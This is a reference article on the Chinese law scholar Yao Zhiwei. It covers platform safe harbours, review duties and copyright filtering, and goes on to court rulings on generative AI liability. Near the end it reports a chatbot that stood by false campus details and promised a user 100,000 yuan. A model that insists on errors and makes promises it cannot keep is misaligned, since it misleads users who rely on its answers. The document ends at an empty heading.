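# Yao Zhiwei: career and work on platform liability and generative AI in China

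## Yao Zhiwei's career and the law of platform liability

Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟) is a Chinese scholar of internet law at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics (广东财经大学) in Guangzhou. He studies when companies that run online services should be liable for unlawful content that others post, such as a film uploaded without permission or a merchant's listing for a counterfeit handbag. In 2023 he extended this work to generative AI, where the company's own model produces the content and it is harder to distinguish host from author.

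Yao's 2018 article is about a conflict in Chinese law. Courts hearing damages claims do not expect a platform to search its users' posts for infringement, but regulators do expect it to look for content that the state prohibits.

### Posts, projects and publications

Most of the confirmed facts about Yao's career come from one line of a table in *广东省高等教育“冲补强”提升计划期满考核高校建设成效简况表* (2025), in which Guangdong University of Finance and Economics reported its results under a provincial development programme. The table lists Yao as male and aged 43. Ages on the form are 2025 minus the year of birth, so he was born in 1982.

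He holds a doctorate, though the table does not name the university that awarded it. The form defines overseas experience as a degree from an institution outside mainland China or more than ten months of continuous teaching or research at one. The table lists him as having none, so his doctorate must be from the mainland. His first dated distinction is from 2014, when Guangdong province selected him for a training scheme for university staff (广东省高校培养对象). This suggests he was already teaching in the province, though the table does not give his employer for that year.

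*公法阴影下的避风港* ("The safe harbour in the shadow of public law"), an article by Yao, appeared in the first 2018 issue of the *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论), a Chinese law journal. Its author note describes him as an associate professor at the law school of Guangdong University of Finance (广东金融学院), a different university from his present one despite the similar name. The 2025 return lists Guangdong University of Finance as his previous employer and January 2019 as his starting date at his present university. At some point between the 2018 article and the return, he rose to the senior professional grade (正高), the grade of a full professor. He supervises master's students.

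*生成式人工智能内容风险的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the content risks of generative AI"; Yao and Li, 2023), the second of Yao's main articles, appeared in the social science edition of the *Journal of Xi'an Jiaotong University*. It lists both authors under the Institute for Rule of Law and Economic Development (法治与经济发展研究所) of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics. The co-author, Li Zhuolin, entered the university as a master's student in September 2022. Yao may have been Li's supervisor, since professors often publish with master's students they supervise, but the university's return does not name Li's supervisor.

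The 2023 article credits a key project of the National Social Science Fund, number 18VHJ011. The first two digits suggest that the grant was awarded in 2018, before Yao changed universities. It is unclear who led the project. It is not among the forty national projects that the university listed for 2021 to 2025, so another institution may have held the grant, or it may have ended before 2021.

Yao's links to the university's AI law bodies are less certain. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, lists the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence Law as one of its lead author's affiliations. The paper does not name the center's director, and there is no confirmation that Yao holds the post. Sun Zhanli leads the university's research team on "smart rule of law" (智慧法治), which has 200,000 yuan in provincial funding for 2022 to 2026. Yao's membership in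 the team is also unconfirmed.

The same caution applies to advisory work. According to the return, the university's law discipline took part in the deliberations on China's E-Commerce Law and in drafting the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, an expert proposal with no legal force, but the return does not name the people involved. The E-Commerce Law came into force the month Yao arrived, so any work the university did on its drafting came before then. He may have advised on either text in another capacity, but no source confirms it.

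His undergraduate education, the university and year of his doctorate, any posts before 2018 and the date of his promotion also remain unconfirmed. Details about Yao Xiaolin, a different scholar who teaches law at the same university, could easily be mistaken for his. Guangdong University of Finance and Economics' *Yao Xiaolin* (2017) describes a scholar of jurisprudence and local legislation, born in 1972, with degrees from Hunan Normal, Fudan and Renmin universities.

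### Why safe harbours exist

The companies in Yao's 2018 article host, link to or transmit content that other people create. Chinese law calls them network service providers. A large video site receives far more uploads than its staff could watch. If it had to pay damages for every infringing upload, it would have to check everything in advance or stop accepting uploads. A safe harbour rule spares the provider those damages if it meets certain conditions.

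The model is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 United States statute. Yao describes how the European Union, Japan and Taiwan adopted versions of it, and treats Article 36 of China's Tort Liability Law as another transplant. In his account, the rule both limits damages and relieves the provider of any general duty to check what its users post. Under section 512(m), a provider does not have to monitor its service or search for infringement to be protected, and Article 15 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive forbids member states from imposing a general duty to do so. Without this second protection, the limit on damages would do little for a company that a court could find at fault for failing to search.

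China's version covers more rights than the American one. Section 512 deals with copyright, while Article 36 covers civil rights and interests in general, including reputation, privacy and trade marks. A site can often recognise a pirated copy of a famous film, but it is much harder to tell from an angry post alone whether what it says about a business is defamatory or true.

### How notice and removal works

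A safe harbour usually requires the provider to remove material after notice. Under Article 36, a person whose rights a user has infringed can notify the provider, which must then promptly take "necessary measures", such as deleting the item, blocking it or disabling a link to it. A provider that fails to do so becomes jointly liable with the user, but only for the additional harm that results from its failure. Suppose a user uploads a film on 1 March, the studio notifies the site on 10 March and the site leaves the film up until the end of the month. The user is liable for all of the harm, and the site shares liability only for the harm its delay added after the notice. Under a separate paragraph of the article, a provider that knows of an infringement and does nothing is liable even without a notice.

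Chinese scholars disagree about what kind of rule notice-and-removal is. *《电子商务法》“通知-删除”规则之检讨* ("A review of the notice-and-removal rule in the E-Commerce Law") treats it as an exemption from liability. On this reading, a provider need not decide which side is right, and if it follows the procedure it is not liable even where the infringement was real. *论网络服务提供者对侵权通知的审查义务* (2024), an article on how providers should handle infringement notices, interprets it as a rule that assigns liability according to fault.

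The wording of Article 36 fits the second reading better, since it sets out when a provider is liable and does not grant immunity for removing content. The choice of reading matters most when a notice is weak. A provider that treats the rule as a grant of immunity has good reason to delete, because deletion preserves its immunity and any harm falls on the user. If liability depends on fault, a provider that examines a weak notice with reasonable care and rejects it has a defence, even if the complaint later turns out to be justified.

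### The duty to review and the duty of care

Neither reading settles what a provider must do before anyone complains. To address this, Yao distinguishes two duties that other writers often treat as one. The duty to review (审查义务) requires a provider to actively check third-party content and stop whatever is unlawful. Yao means a general duty covering all content, not a duty to check particular material in particular circumstances, which neither the EU directive nor Chinese law rules out. The duty of care (注意义务) requires a provider to take care not to harm others. It can require the provider to act against an infringement it has noticed or should have noticed, but not to search for infringements.

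Yao argues that a provider's duty of care is separate from a general duty to review. Section 512(m) and Article 15 of the EU directive release providers from the general duty to review. If the two duties were the same, these provisions would also have released providers from any obligation to be careful, and nobody reads them that way. The argument shows that the duties differ, but it does not settle how much care a provider owes.

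The Supreme People's Court's rules on online copyright disputes illustrate the difference. A court should not find a provider at fault merely because it did not search its users' uploads for infringement. But the court may conclude that the provider should have known about a popular film if the film was on its home page, where its staff could plainly see it.

The Chinese word for review (审查) can be confusing because scholars use it both for searching all of a platform's content and for the much smaller task of checking infringement notices. The 2024 article on infringement notices argues that providers should have a duty to "review" each notice by asking whether the sender's evidence makes ownership and infringement more likely than not. It treats this as part of the duty of care. A scholar can support this duty while rejecting a duty to search all content.

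The other distinction behind Yao's work is between public law and private law. Public law covers what the state requires of a company, on threat of penalties, while private law covers what the company owes other private parties, typically damages. China's exemption from the duty to review belongs to private law. But under public law, the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to manage the information their users publish, and regulators interpret this to include checking it.

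In *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* ("Public-law reflections on how platform content is regulated"), Kong explains that the state relies on companies in this way because its agencies lack the technical means and staff to police online speech directly. The agencies instead impose duties on platforms and leave the policing to them. Kong objects that the statutes are vague about what content is unlawful and what the duty to review requires. A platform that faces penalties under a vague rule has an incentive to remove lawful speech too. Because the removal looks like a private company's decision, it escapes the limits that public law would place on an agency.

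### From Article 36 to the Civil Code

When Yao wrote his 2018 article, the general rule on online infringement was Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law, in force since July 2010. The first major change came on 1 January 2019, when the E-Commerce Law gave online marketplaces a more detailed procedure for intellectual property complaints. Ma and Xie (2019), in *论“通知—移除”规则中网络服务平台的法律责任* ("On the legal liability of platforms under the notice-and-removal rule"), criticised this procedure for making platforms remove listings mechanically. Because the procedure treats notices as truthful, a malicious one can get an honest merchant's listing removed. They proposed relying on the general fault principle and adjusting the platform's duty of care to the type of right, the completeness of the notice and the platform's capacity.

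The Civil Code replaced the Tort Liability Law on 1 January 2021 and divided the content of Article 36 among Articles 1194 to 1197. A notice must now include preliminary evidence of infringement and the sender's true identity. The provider must forward it to the user and choose measures that suit the evidence and the type of service, which leaves more room for judgement than automatic deletion. The user can reply with a statement denying infringement. The provider forwards this to the complainant and must lift its measures if the complainant neither sues nor complains to the authorities within a reasonable time. Anyone who causes harm by sending a wrongful notice is liable for it. Chen (2023) traces the rule through these stages in *電子商取引における知的財産保護とECプラットフォームの責任*, a Japanese-language study of platform liability in Chinese e-commerce, and considers the effects of both the Code and the 2020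 trade agreement between China and the United States.

Article 36 made a provider liable if it "knows" that a user is infringing and does not act. Article 1197 changes this to "knows or should know", which bears directly on the duty of care. The Supreme People's Court had already applied the "should know" standard to online copyright, and the Code extends it to every kind of civil right.

However, Articles 1194 to 1197 of the Code do not include the exemption from the duty to review, and neither did Article 36. Yao notes that under Article 36 the exemption rested on the Supreme People's Court's copyright rules and on a commentary by the legislature's legal staff, who wrote that providers of technical services have no general duty to review. American and European legislators stated this part of the safe harbour explicitly, but in China it still depends on interpretation.

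## The 2018 argument: platforms caught between two duties

In the 2018 article, Yao calls the conflict between the public-law duty to review and the private-law exemption from it a "paradoxical parallel" (悖论式并行). The two rules can coexist as long as regulators apply the duty and courts hearing damages claims apply the exemption. But if a court uses the public-law duty to decide a private claim, the platform may owe damages for infringements that the safe harbour ought to cover.

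### How public law imposes the duty

Yao finds the duty to review in three kinds of rule. The first explicitly requires inspection. Under Article 14 of the measures on online food safety violations, a platform where merchants sell food must inspect their conduct and the information they post. The second requires a standing system. Article 26 of the Online Trading Measures, for example, required marketplaces to set up inspection and monitoring of their merchants' listings. The third implies the duty. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law, on managing users' posts, does not mention inspection, but Yao reads a duty to review into it because the national internet regulator's rules for online forums, issued under that law, require operators to review posts and patrol public content in real time.

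This reading of the Cybersecurity Law is open to challenge. Yin Peipei (2018), in *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则* ("The principle of fault in network security penalties"), points out that an operator's duty to act begins only when it has discovered unlawful information. The law therefore gives no basis for punishing an operator over content that it did not or could not find. But Yin also reports that agencies ignore fault when they impose penalties. Kong likewise describes agencies asking only whether unlawful content was on the platform, which amounts to strict liability. A company deciding whether to hire reviewers will look at what agencies do, so the pressure Yao describes is real even if Yin is right about the statute.

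The penalties are mainly administrative. Kong wrote in 2020 that they began with a warning and confiscation of unlawful income. For serious cases or a refusal to correct, they rose to fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan and possible closure of the site, with separate fines for the managers responsible. Yao adds that a site that does not review may face criminal punishment, but the risk is remote. The offence of refusing to perform network security duties applies only after a company has defied an order to correct. In an article on how criminal law treats these duties, *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, Cheng Yiqiao (2026) notes that courts have seldom applied the offence in almost ten years and that scholars call it a "zombie clause".

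### Two cases that borrowed the public duty

In 2004 a user of a Sohu bulletin board posted an article calling the company Lantian Technology a gang of swindlers. Lantian sued Sohu in Suzhou but could not prove that it had ever sent a notice, so its claim depended on whether Sohu should have checked the post without being notified. The court held that it should have, reasoning that Sohu had to check posts, by hand or by software, against the nine kinds of prohibited information listed in the State Council's Measures on Internet Information Services. The court called this a duty of prudent care. Yao objects that it was in effect a duty to review, which the court had taken directly from a regulatory measure and applied in tort law.

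Yao fears that courts could apply the same reasoning to any kind of infringement. The Suzhou court did not go that far, and expressly distinguished Sohu's duty from the one that applies in online copyright disputes. The court may also have misread the Measures, which, as Kong points out, required a provider to act only when it found content that obviously belonged to a prohibited category. An angry post about a technology company may not meet that standard, and Sohu could have argued this without any theory of public and private law.

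In *Gangyi v. Guxiang* (港益诉谷翔), a trade mark case against Google's Chinese company, the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled in 2008 that Google's paid keyword service was advertising and that the company was an advertising publisher. Article 27 of the Advertising Law then in force, a public-law rule, required publishers to check advertisements. The court held the company liable because it had not done so, but did not explain in detail how this failure made it responsible for a trade mark infringement. Yao offers a plausible explanation that the court did not give: breaking a public-law rule shows a lack of reasonable care, which is fault, and fault leads to liability. Chinese scholars commonly treat statutes as a source of the duty of care, and Yao quotes one, Qu Maohui, who includes statutes outside civil law.

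### One film on Tudou

*Xinchuan v. Tudou* (新传诉土豆), a 2008 case in the Shanghai High People's Court, is the most troubling of the three for platforms because Tudou had done what the regulator asked. A user had uploaded *Crazy Stone* (疯狂的石头), a popular film at the time, to the video-sharing site without permission.

The rules for online video that Yao cites require a licensed site to employ reviewers and check programmes for ten kinds of prohibited content, mostly political, pornographic or violent. A reviewer may find none of this in a film and approve it, and the copyright owner may then sue. In the Tudou case, the court reasoned that although the site's staff were looking mainly for other things, anyone reviewing uploads would have noticed that this one infringed copyright. Tudou therefore should have known about the infringement, which was enough to put it at fault.

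If Tudou had not reviewed the film, the copyright owner's claim would be weaker, since a failure to search is not fault in itself and no employee would have seen the film. But the regulator could penalise Tudou for having no review. Reviewing the film avoids that penalty but gives the owner the evidence it needs. Yao adds that the site may also be liable if a reviewer wrongly blocks a lawful upload.

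The court's inference is reasonable here, because a person who watches a current hit on a site for user uploads can guess that the uploader does not own it. Yao cites the copyright scholar Wang Qian's view that reviewers can make this preliminary judgement. The inference is much weaker for an obscure song, or for a clip whose uploader may have a licence. Yao warns that the court's reasoning would expose every provider that carries out required review to a high duty of care, but a case about a famous film cannot justify a rule that broad.

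The cases show that courts could reason in this way, but they are also too old to show how often courts still did so in 2018. All three began before Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law took effect in 2010 and before the Supreme People's Court adopted its online copyright rules in 2012. Yao cites no later judgment that follows them.

### A firewall between public and private law

Yao traces the problem to the growth of regulation. The state now regulates conduct that private law also governs, so courts need a principle for deciding when a breach of one body of rules matters under the other. Chinese contract law has one. It voids contracts that violate a mandatory provision of a law or administrative regulation, a category that excludes lesser rules such as a ministry's notice. Lawyers call this kind of rule a channelling clause (转介条款) because it determines which public-law rules count in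 a private lawsuit. Chinese tort law has no such clause, and in Yao's view this leads courts to treat the breach of any public-law rule as a failure of care.

His model for a "firewall" is Article 184(2) of Taiwan's Civil Code, under which a person who breaks a law protecting others is liable for the resulting harm unless they prove they were not negligent. The law broken must be a protective norm (保护性规范). Under Yao's test, the rule must describe a duty of conduct clearly enough, the claimant must belong to the group the rule is meant to protect, and the harm must be to an interest it protects.

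Yao applies the test to Article 27 of the old Advertising Law. The article placed a clear duty of conduct on publishers, who had to check supporting documents, verify an advertisement's content and refuse advertisements with false content or incomplete papers. To find whom the duty protects, Yao looks at Article 1, which sets out the law's purposes and mentions consumers. The wording of Article 27 fits this purpose, since verifying content helps to stop false advertising. Neither article mentions trade mark owners or their marks. The rule therefore fails the test on both the claimant and the interest, and Google's failure to check advertisements should not have counted as fault towards Gangyi.

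Yao's conclusion holds even if a trade mark owner argues that Article 1 also refers to economic order, which counterfeit advertising disturbs. The test requires an identifiable group, and "economic order" does not identify one.

The firewall helps less in the other two cases. The list of prohibited information in the Sohu case includes insults, defamation and infringements of others' lawful rights. A defamed company can plausibly say that this item exists to protect it, so Sohu would have to argue that the list does not impose a clear duty to search. Yao does not apply the test to that case. The firewall does not help Tudou at all, because Tudou had broken no public-law rule.

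Some public-law rules also deal directly with copyright. Jiao Heping (2023), in *算法私人执法对版权公共领域的侵蚀及其应对*, an article on how automated enforcement erodes the public domain, cites a 2015 notice in which the National Copyright Administration tells cloud-storage services to use effective technical measures to block and remove infringing works on their own initiative. The notice clearly protects copyright owners. If such a notice counted as a protective norm, the firewall would let in the duty Yao wants to keep out, and a clause on the Taiwanese model would require the platform to prove that it was not negligent. Yao could avoid this by admitting only laws and administrative regulations, as the contract rule does. His article does not say whether the tort clause should have that limit.

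### Immunity for required review

For Tudou's problem, Yao proposes a different remedy, an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court protecting providers that carry out the review public law requires. Courts could not treat this review as contact with the content that raises the provider's duty of care, so they could not infer from it that the provider should have known of an infringement. The legislature could later add a similar clause to the Copyright Law.

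He relies on American precedent. A House report on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act explained that a provider should not lose its safe harbour for monitoring its service for infringement. A federal court in California took a similar view in *Hendrickson v. eBay* in 2001. Both concerned voluntary monitoring, and the case for protection is stronger when the state requires it, because the provider cannot avoid the risk by stopping. *《电子商务法》“通知-删除”规则之检讨* similarly concludes that the law should not increase marketplaces' liability for choosing to examine the merits of complaints.

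Yao's proposed clause covers only what a provider should have known. If a reviewer recognises a pirated film and approves it anyway, Article 36 would still make the site liable. This limit is sensible, but copyright owners would find it hard to prove what a reviewer knew, and a site might tell its reviewers to ignore copyright.

The clause also leaves out wrongful removal, although Yao lists it among the platform's risks. Extending the immunity to cover it would help platforms at users' expense. Kong describes how little protection users already have. Platforms write the terms of service and often give no detailed reasons for a removal, and users can usually sue them only for breaching those terms. Keyword filters also make crude mistakes. One removed the national weather service's yellow typhoon warning because "yellow" is also slang for pornography. In the article, Yao treats the conflict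 almost entirely as one between platforms and the people who sue them, and says little about users whose lawful posts are removed.

Kong would narrow the public duty. A platform would have to remove content on its own judgement only if an ordinary reasonable person could see that it was unlawful. Otherwise, it would wait for an instruction from the authorities. Unlike either of Yao's remedies, this would reduce the pressure to delete doubtful posts.

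### Technical review and copyright filters

At the end of the article, Yao suggested that providers could meet their public-law duty with content-recognition software and similar tools. He noted that private law might be moving the same way. The European Commission had proposed in 2016 that some platforms use such tools against piracy, and Cui Guobin, a law professor at Tsinghua University, had argued in 2017 for a copyright filtering duty in China. If private law also came to require technical review, the two duties would match again. Yao did not pursue the idea because his article dealt with existing law.

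He returned to it in 2019 with *技术性审查* ("Technical review"), an article in the journal *Studies in Law and Business* (法商研究) on how to resolve the dilemma of the public-law duty. Kong uses the term for a compromise in which platforms need not have staff check every post before publication, but regulators may require them to run suitable screening software. A platform that installs and operates the software has met its duty, even if some unlawful content gets through. Smaller companies could buy the service from others. Kong would limit this requirement to content that harms the public interest, and would not require general screening for private infringements such as piracy.

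Technical review would also weaken the reasoning in the Tudou case. If software scans *Crazy Stone* for pornography and passes it, no employee has watched the film, so nobody can be presumed to have recognised it. But this defence fails if the site also runs copyright software and the film produces a match.

Cui disputes the premise that the safe harbour is worth protecting. In *网络服务商共同侵权制度之重塑* ("A Farewell to Safe Harbor"), he argues that it has lowered providers' duty of care too far and left them little reason to prevent piracy. He wants China to abandon the American model and return to ordinary tort rules. On this view, the Tudou judgment looks much like an ordinary finding of negligence. As matching software improves, the volume of uploads also becomes a weaker reason for a safe harbour, at least for exact copies of works that owners have registered.

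Cui's argument is about what the law should be. Chen Jinchuan (2024), in *对网络服务提供者版权过滤义务的审视* ("A review of providers' copyright filtering duty"), examines what it already requires and finds no duty to filter. The Supreme People's Court's copyright rules exclude active monitoring, and the Civil Code's notice procedure applies only after an infringement has happened. Chen Jinchuan argues that reading a filtering duty into the "necessary measures" a provider must take after notice would upset the balance of the whole procedure. He also objects on practical grounds that filters need a database of works and cannot make legal judgements. A new statute could remove the textual objections but would still face the practical ones.

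Cui addresses the harder question of how copyright filtering affects lawful speech in *網絡版權內容過濾措施的言論保護審查*. He argues that infringing copies have no claim to protection as speech and that copyright law already allows quotation and other fair uses. He considers filtering acceptable if it targets copies of a substantial part of a work, uses reasonable matching standards and includes human correction of mistakes. He thinks platforms are very unlikely to choose to filter too much.

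Jiao gives reasons to doubt this. Copyright owners sue platforms more often than users do, so a platform lowers its legal risk by choosing a stricter filter. YouTube's system blocked a video of a film critic and his friends talking in a car about a film, though the video showed none of the film. It also blocked NASA's own 13-minute video about the Curiosity rover because a news company had registered matching footage. YouTube restored the video after NASA complained, but the system blocked it again a few days later because of another company's claim. These individual cases do not show how common errors are, but the NASA case shows that human correction, which Cui's defence depends on, does not always last.

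Filtering before publication also deprives users of their right of reply, because when software blocks an upload there is no complaint to answer. Jiao proposes letting users mark uploads as lawful in advance, as German law does, and letting them appeal to a human reviewer.

Other scholars take positions between a general duty to filter and no duty. Liu Jianhua and Zhang Junfa (2024), in *版权“算法过滤”的中国选择* ("China's choice on algorithmic copyright filtering"), reject a general duty but would let courts consider filtering when deciding whether a platform was at fault. For a large platform, that could amount to a duty in practice, because not having a filter would count against it. *开放创新范式下版权过滤的合作机制构建* (2025), an article on cooperation over copyright filtering, would leave the choice to platforms and the market. A voluntary system needs something like Yao's immunity, because few companies will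 install a filter if courts then treat it as proof that they should have known about the infringing material it missed.

### What later law adopted

Neither remedy appears in the Civil Code's articles on online infringement. The Supreme People's Court's copyright rules, revised in December 2020, offer something slightly closer to the immunity. Article 9 requires courts deciding whether a provider should have known of an infringement to consider whether it took reasonable steps to prevent infringement, so a platform can cite its review in its favour. But the same article lists selecting, editing and recommending content as signs of knowledge. Courts weigh these factors together, which gives platforms much less certainty than the rule Yao wanted.

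The quality of the review also matters. In the writer Han Han's case against Baidu, the company had tried to stop piracy by blocking files that matched both an author's name and a title. The court found that even this would delete lawful material by mistake, and did not accept it as a reasonable way to prevent infringement.

European law changed sooner. The proposal Yao mentioned became Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which requires platforms to make their best efforts to keep specified works off their services once the owners have supplied the necessary information. The directive does not mention filters, but Jiao reports that scholars generally think platforms have no other practical way to comply.

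China's E-Commerce Law is under revision, so its rules for marketplaces may change. In *电商平台制度如何适应AI发展趋势* (财新网, 2026), an article on adapting platform rules to AI, Liu Chunquan argues that the law's low threshold for platforms has not served the leading companies well and, in some sectors, helped newcomers overtake them through subsidies and lax local supervision.

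## From platforms to generative AI: who answers for the output

In the disputes behind Yao's 2018 article, a user had written the post or uploaded the film, and the courts had to decide how far the company shared responsibility for it. With generative AI there may be no such user. If someone asks a chatbot about a local dentist and it falsely replies that she lost her licence for fraud, the company's model composed that statement, and the person asking only typed a question.

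Removal also works less well with chatbots. A video site can delete a pirated copy of a film, but a chatbot has no page about the dentist to take down, and it may produce a similar sentence for the next person who asks.

### What the Interim Measures require

China regulates these services mainly through the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Zou writes in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* that the Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. A small website that forwards its users' requests to another company's model is therefore a provider too.

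Some duties apply before anyone uses the service. Providers must train on lawfully sourced data without infringing intellectual property. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the regulator. Once the service is running, the provider must label generated images and video and handle complaints. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

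Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online information content. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("The copyright liability of generative AI platforms"), traces the term to rules from 2020, where it means a person or organisation that makes, copies or publishes content. Xiong finds this label inconsistent with Article 22, which describes the same company as providing a service. Under Article 9, a provider would find it hard to argue to a regulator that the content was its user's.

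The Measures do not settle who pays damages. Their penalties are administrative and based on public-law statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. The dentist would have to sue under the Civil Code, and a court would have to decide whether a breach of the Measures counted in her favour. Yao wrote about the same problem in 2018, for a different kind of defendant.

### Yao and Li's 2023 article

In 2023, Yao returned to liability for content in an article with Li Zhuolin. The journal's record lists the keywords as generative AI, content risk, ChatGPT, information disclosure, responsibility for content and safe harbours, but has no abstract. The keywords do not show which risks Yao and Li considered most serious or what they wanted companies to disclose. Nor do they show whether Yao and Li favoured a safe harbour for AI providers, since an article arguing against one could carry the same keyword.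 There is no confirmed public comment by Yao on these points from 2025 or 2026.

The 2018 article is a better guide to how Yao's ideas apply to AI, because Chinese courts soon began using the Interim Measures in private lawsuits. Xiong cites the article when asking whether regulatory documents can be a direct basis for copyright liability.

### The Ultraman judgment

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first of these cases on 8 February 2024. The claimant held Chinese rights in Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The defendant ran a website called Tab, which used another company's model to generate pictures for paying members. When a user asked for a picture of Ultraman, the site returned one that closely resembled the character.

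The court found that Tab had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, because some pictures copied Ultraman's original features and others kept those features while adding new ones. It ordered the site to stop generating such pictures and to strengthen measures such as keyword filtering, so that ordinary requests involving Ultraman would no longer produce a substantially similar image. It refused to order the deletion of Ultraman material from the training data because Tab had not trained the model.

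To award damages, the court had to make a separate finding of fault, and for this it turned to the Interim Measures. It found that Tab had no proper complaints channel, did not warn users that they might infringe others' rights, and did not label its pictures clearly as AI-generated. The claimant had asked for 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded 10,000, including the claimant's reasonable costs.

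The reasoning resembles that of the Suzhou court in the Sohu case, which also based the duty of care on a regulatory measure. Yao's 2018 test for protective norms would give a mixed result here. A complaints channel plausibly exists for people such as copyright owners, and a warning may discourage users from infringing. The label is harder to justify, since labelling a copy of Ultraman does not make it infringe any less. The court reasoned that a label also helps the owner, who can see that a machine made the picture and choose a remedy to suit. This benefit is a weak reason for treating a missing label as a cause of the infringement.

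The Measures are also departmental rules. If Yao's proposed tort clause covered only laws and administrative regulations, breaching the Measures would not by itself have established fault for any of the three failings. The court would have had to explain why a careful company would have taken the required steps even without the Measures. This would not have been difficult for the complaints channel, because the Civil Code's notice procedure already depends on owners being able to reach the provider.

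Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("On damages for infringement by generative AI providers"), uses the idea of a protective norm to opposite effect. Xu argues that a provider's fault usually lies in breaching such a norm, and gives two examples from the Interim Measures: the duties to use lawful data and models and to set clear rules for the workers who annotate training data. The first duty is a good candidate under Yao's test in copyright cases, because the same article of the Measures expressly protects intellectual property. The second mainly concerns the quality of training and is much less closely connected to any particular claimant.

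### Is an AI provider still a platform?

Xiong reads the Guangzhou judgment as treating Tab as a content provider that infringed directly, and thinks this was a mistake. Xiong argues that an AI service remains a network service provider and can use the safe harbour. Xiong reasons that the service did not hold the picture before the user asked for it, and could not choose its contents, since the same prompt can produce different results. In Xiong's account, the service also showed the picture only to that user, who decided whether to publish it.

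The last step is a good defence against a claim that the service made a work available to the public, but not against the claim that succeeded in Guangzhou, because a company can infringe the reproduction right by making a copy that only one person sees. For reproduction and adaptation, Xiong has to argue that models learn from many works and generate new content rather than pasting together pieces of old ones. This is a fair description of most output, but it is little help to a provider whose model has produced a recognisable Ultraman.

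Xiong also compares an AI service to a search engine, since both respond to words they cannot predict. A search engine need not check every result in advance, and on this view an AI service need not check every prompt. The service should have known of an infringement only if it steered users towards infringing prompts or could have prevented the output with the technology available. The comparison works less well for results than for prompts. A search engine leads to a page that someone else made, and the rights holder can sue that person. When a model makes the picture, the only other party to sue is the user, who may only have asked for a superhero.

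Xiong would still require a provider to change the relevant model parameters where a particular prompt reliably reproduces a protected work. After a valid notice, the provider should mark the disputed output as possibly infringing, and users should have an effective way to object. Xiong opposes requiring providers to adjust a model in advance, because nobody can yet reliably say which training data caused a given copy. The kind of matching software video sites use is also a poor fit, because it compares uploads with a stored original, and a generated picture is rarely an exact copy.

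These limits are sensible for an obscure illustration that a model happens to reproduce once, but too generous for a famous character. A provider can test whether the word "Ultraman" produces Ultraman without knowing which training image was responsible. Xiong points out that users can get around blocked words, but the Guangzhou order required only that ordinary requests fail.

### The Hangzhou judgments

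The Hangzhou Internet Court heard another Ultraman case in 2024 and took an approach closer to Xiong's. The platform let users upload pictures of a character and train a small add-on model, which other people could use to generate more pictures of it. The court held that the platform had no automatic duty to review prompts or the distribution of generated content in advance. It could be liable for helping users infringe only if it was at fault over a specific infringement. The court found the platform at fault and awarded 30,000 yuan. Xiong reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in full.

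Xiong presents the Guangzhou and Hangzhou rulings as conflicting answers to one question, but they differ partly because the facts did. In Hangzhou, users had supplied the Ultraman pictures and published the add-on models, so the platform could share liability with an uploader, much as in the Tudou case. Tab's users had supplied only words, so a court could apply the hosting rules to the Hangzhou platform and still treat Tab as the maker of its own pictures.

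The same Hangzhou court later dealt with false information, in a case that became public in January 2026. A user had asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong details about a campus. When he challenged them, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider, and that the service was not a product subject to strict liability, so the user had to prove fault. The provider had to keep out illegal content but did not have to guarantee that every answer was accurate. The court rejected the claim because the provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

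That ruling took a position on a question that had divided Chinese scholars. In Xu's survey of the debate, some writers favour liability based on fault and others favour liability without fault. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, an expert proposal, would presume fault unless the provider disproved it. This would make a claim much easier for someone like the dentist, who cannot see how the company tested its model. She would no longer have to find evidence of carelessness inside the company, as the ordinary fault rule requires, because the company would have to show that it had taken care.

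### What a successful claimant can recover

Xu argues that even when a claimant proves fault, awards against AI providers should generally be low. Providers rarely intend a particular infringement, so until they receive notice their fault is normally negligence. The output also reaches only the user who asked for it. If that user spreads it, Xu would hold the user responsible for the further harm under the Civil Code's rule on damage caused by third parties.

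The usual ways of calculating a loss do not help much either. There is no established market price for letting a model draw a character. A provider's records may show how many times its model drew the character, but one character contributes almost nothing to the profits of a general-purpose service. Courts therefore have to choose a figure within the statutory range. Xu thinks that even the 10,000 yuan in the Ultraman case may have been partly punitive if Tab had generated only a few pictures.

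Claims over privacy and reputation are harder, because most people have never sold the use of their name or face and cannot show what they have lost. Xu proposes a fixed range of damages for these claims too. A false statement about a person would count as initial evidence of harm to reputation, which the provider could rebut by showing that users had no reason to believe it. Xu thinks damages for distress are seldom justified. A better remedy is to send a correction to the users who received the false statement, if the provider's records allow it. For the dentist, a correction sent to the forty people who had asked about her might be worth more than a modest payment.

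Courts also traditionally award damages on the assumption that the wrong has stopped, but a provider often cannot promise that a false answer will not recur. Xu would allow a claimant to recover damages for future repetition if it is likely at the time of trial and the provider cannot readily reduce the risk. Without such damages, the claimant would have to wait for the next false answer and sue again.

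Xu accepts that low awards give providers little reason to improve. A model may harm a great many people slightly, and few of them will sue. Xu calls this large-scale micro-infringement (大规模微型侵权) and concludes that private damages cannot prevent it without administrative penalties. The conclusion is persuasive, but fines would give AI providers the same incentive to block too much that Kong described for platforms. Xu's article deals with damages and does not address this risk.

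### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

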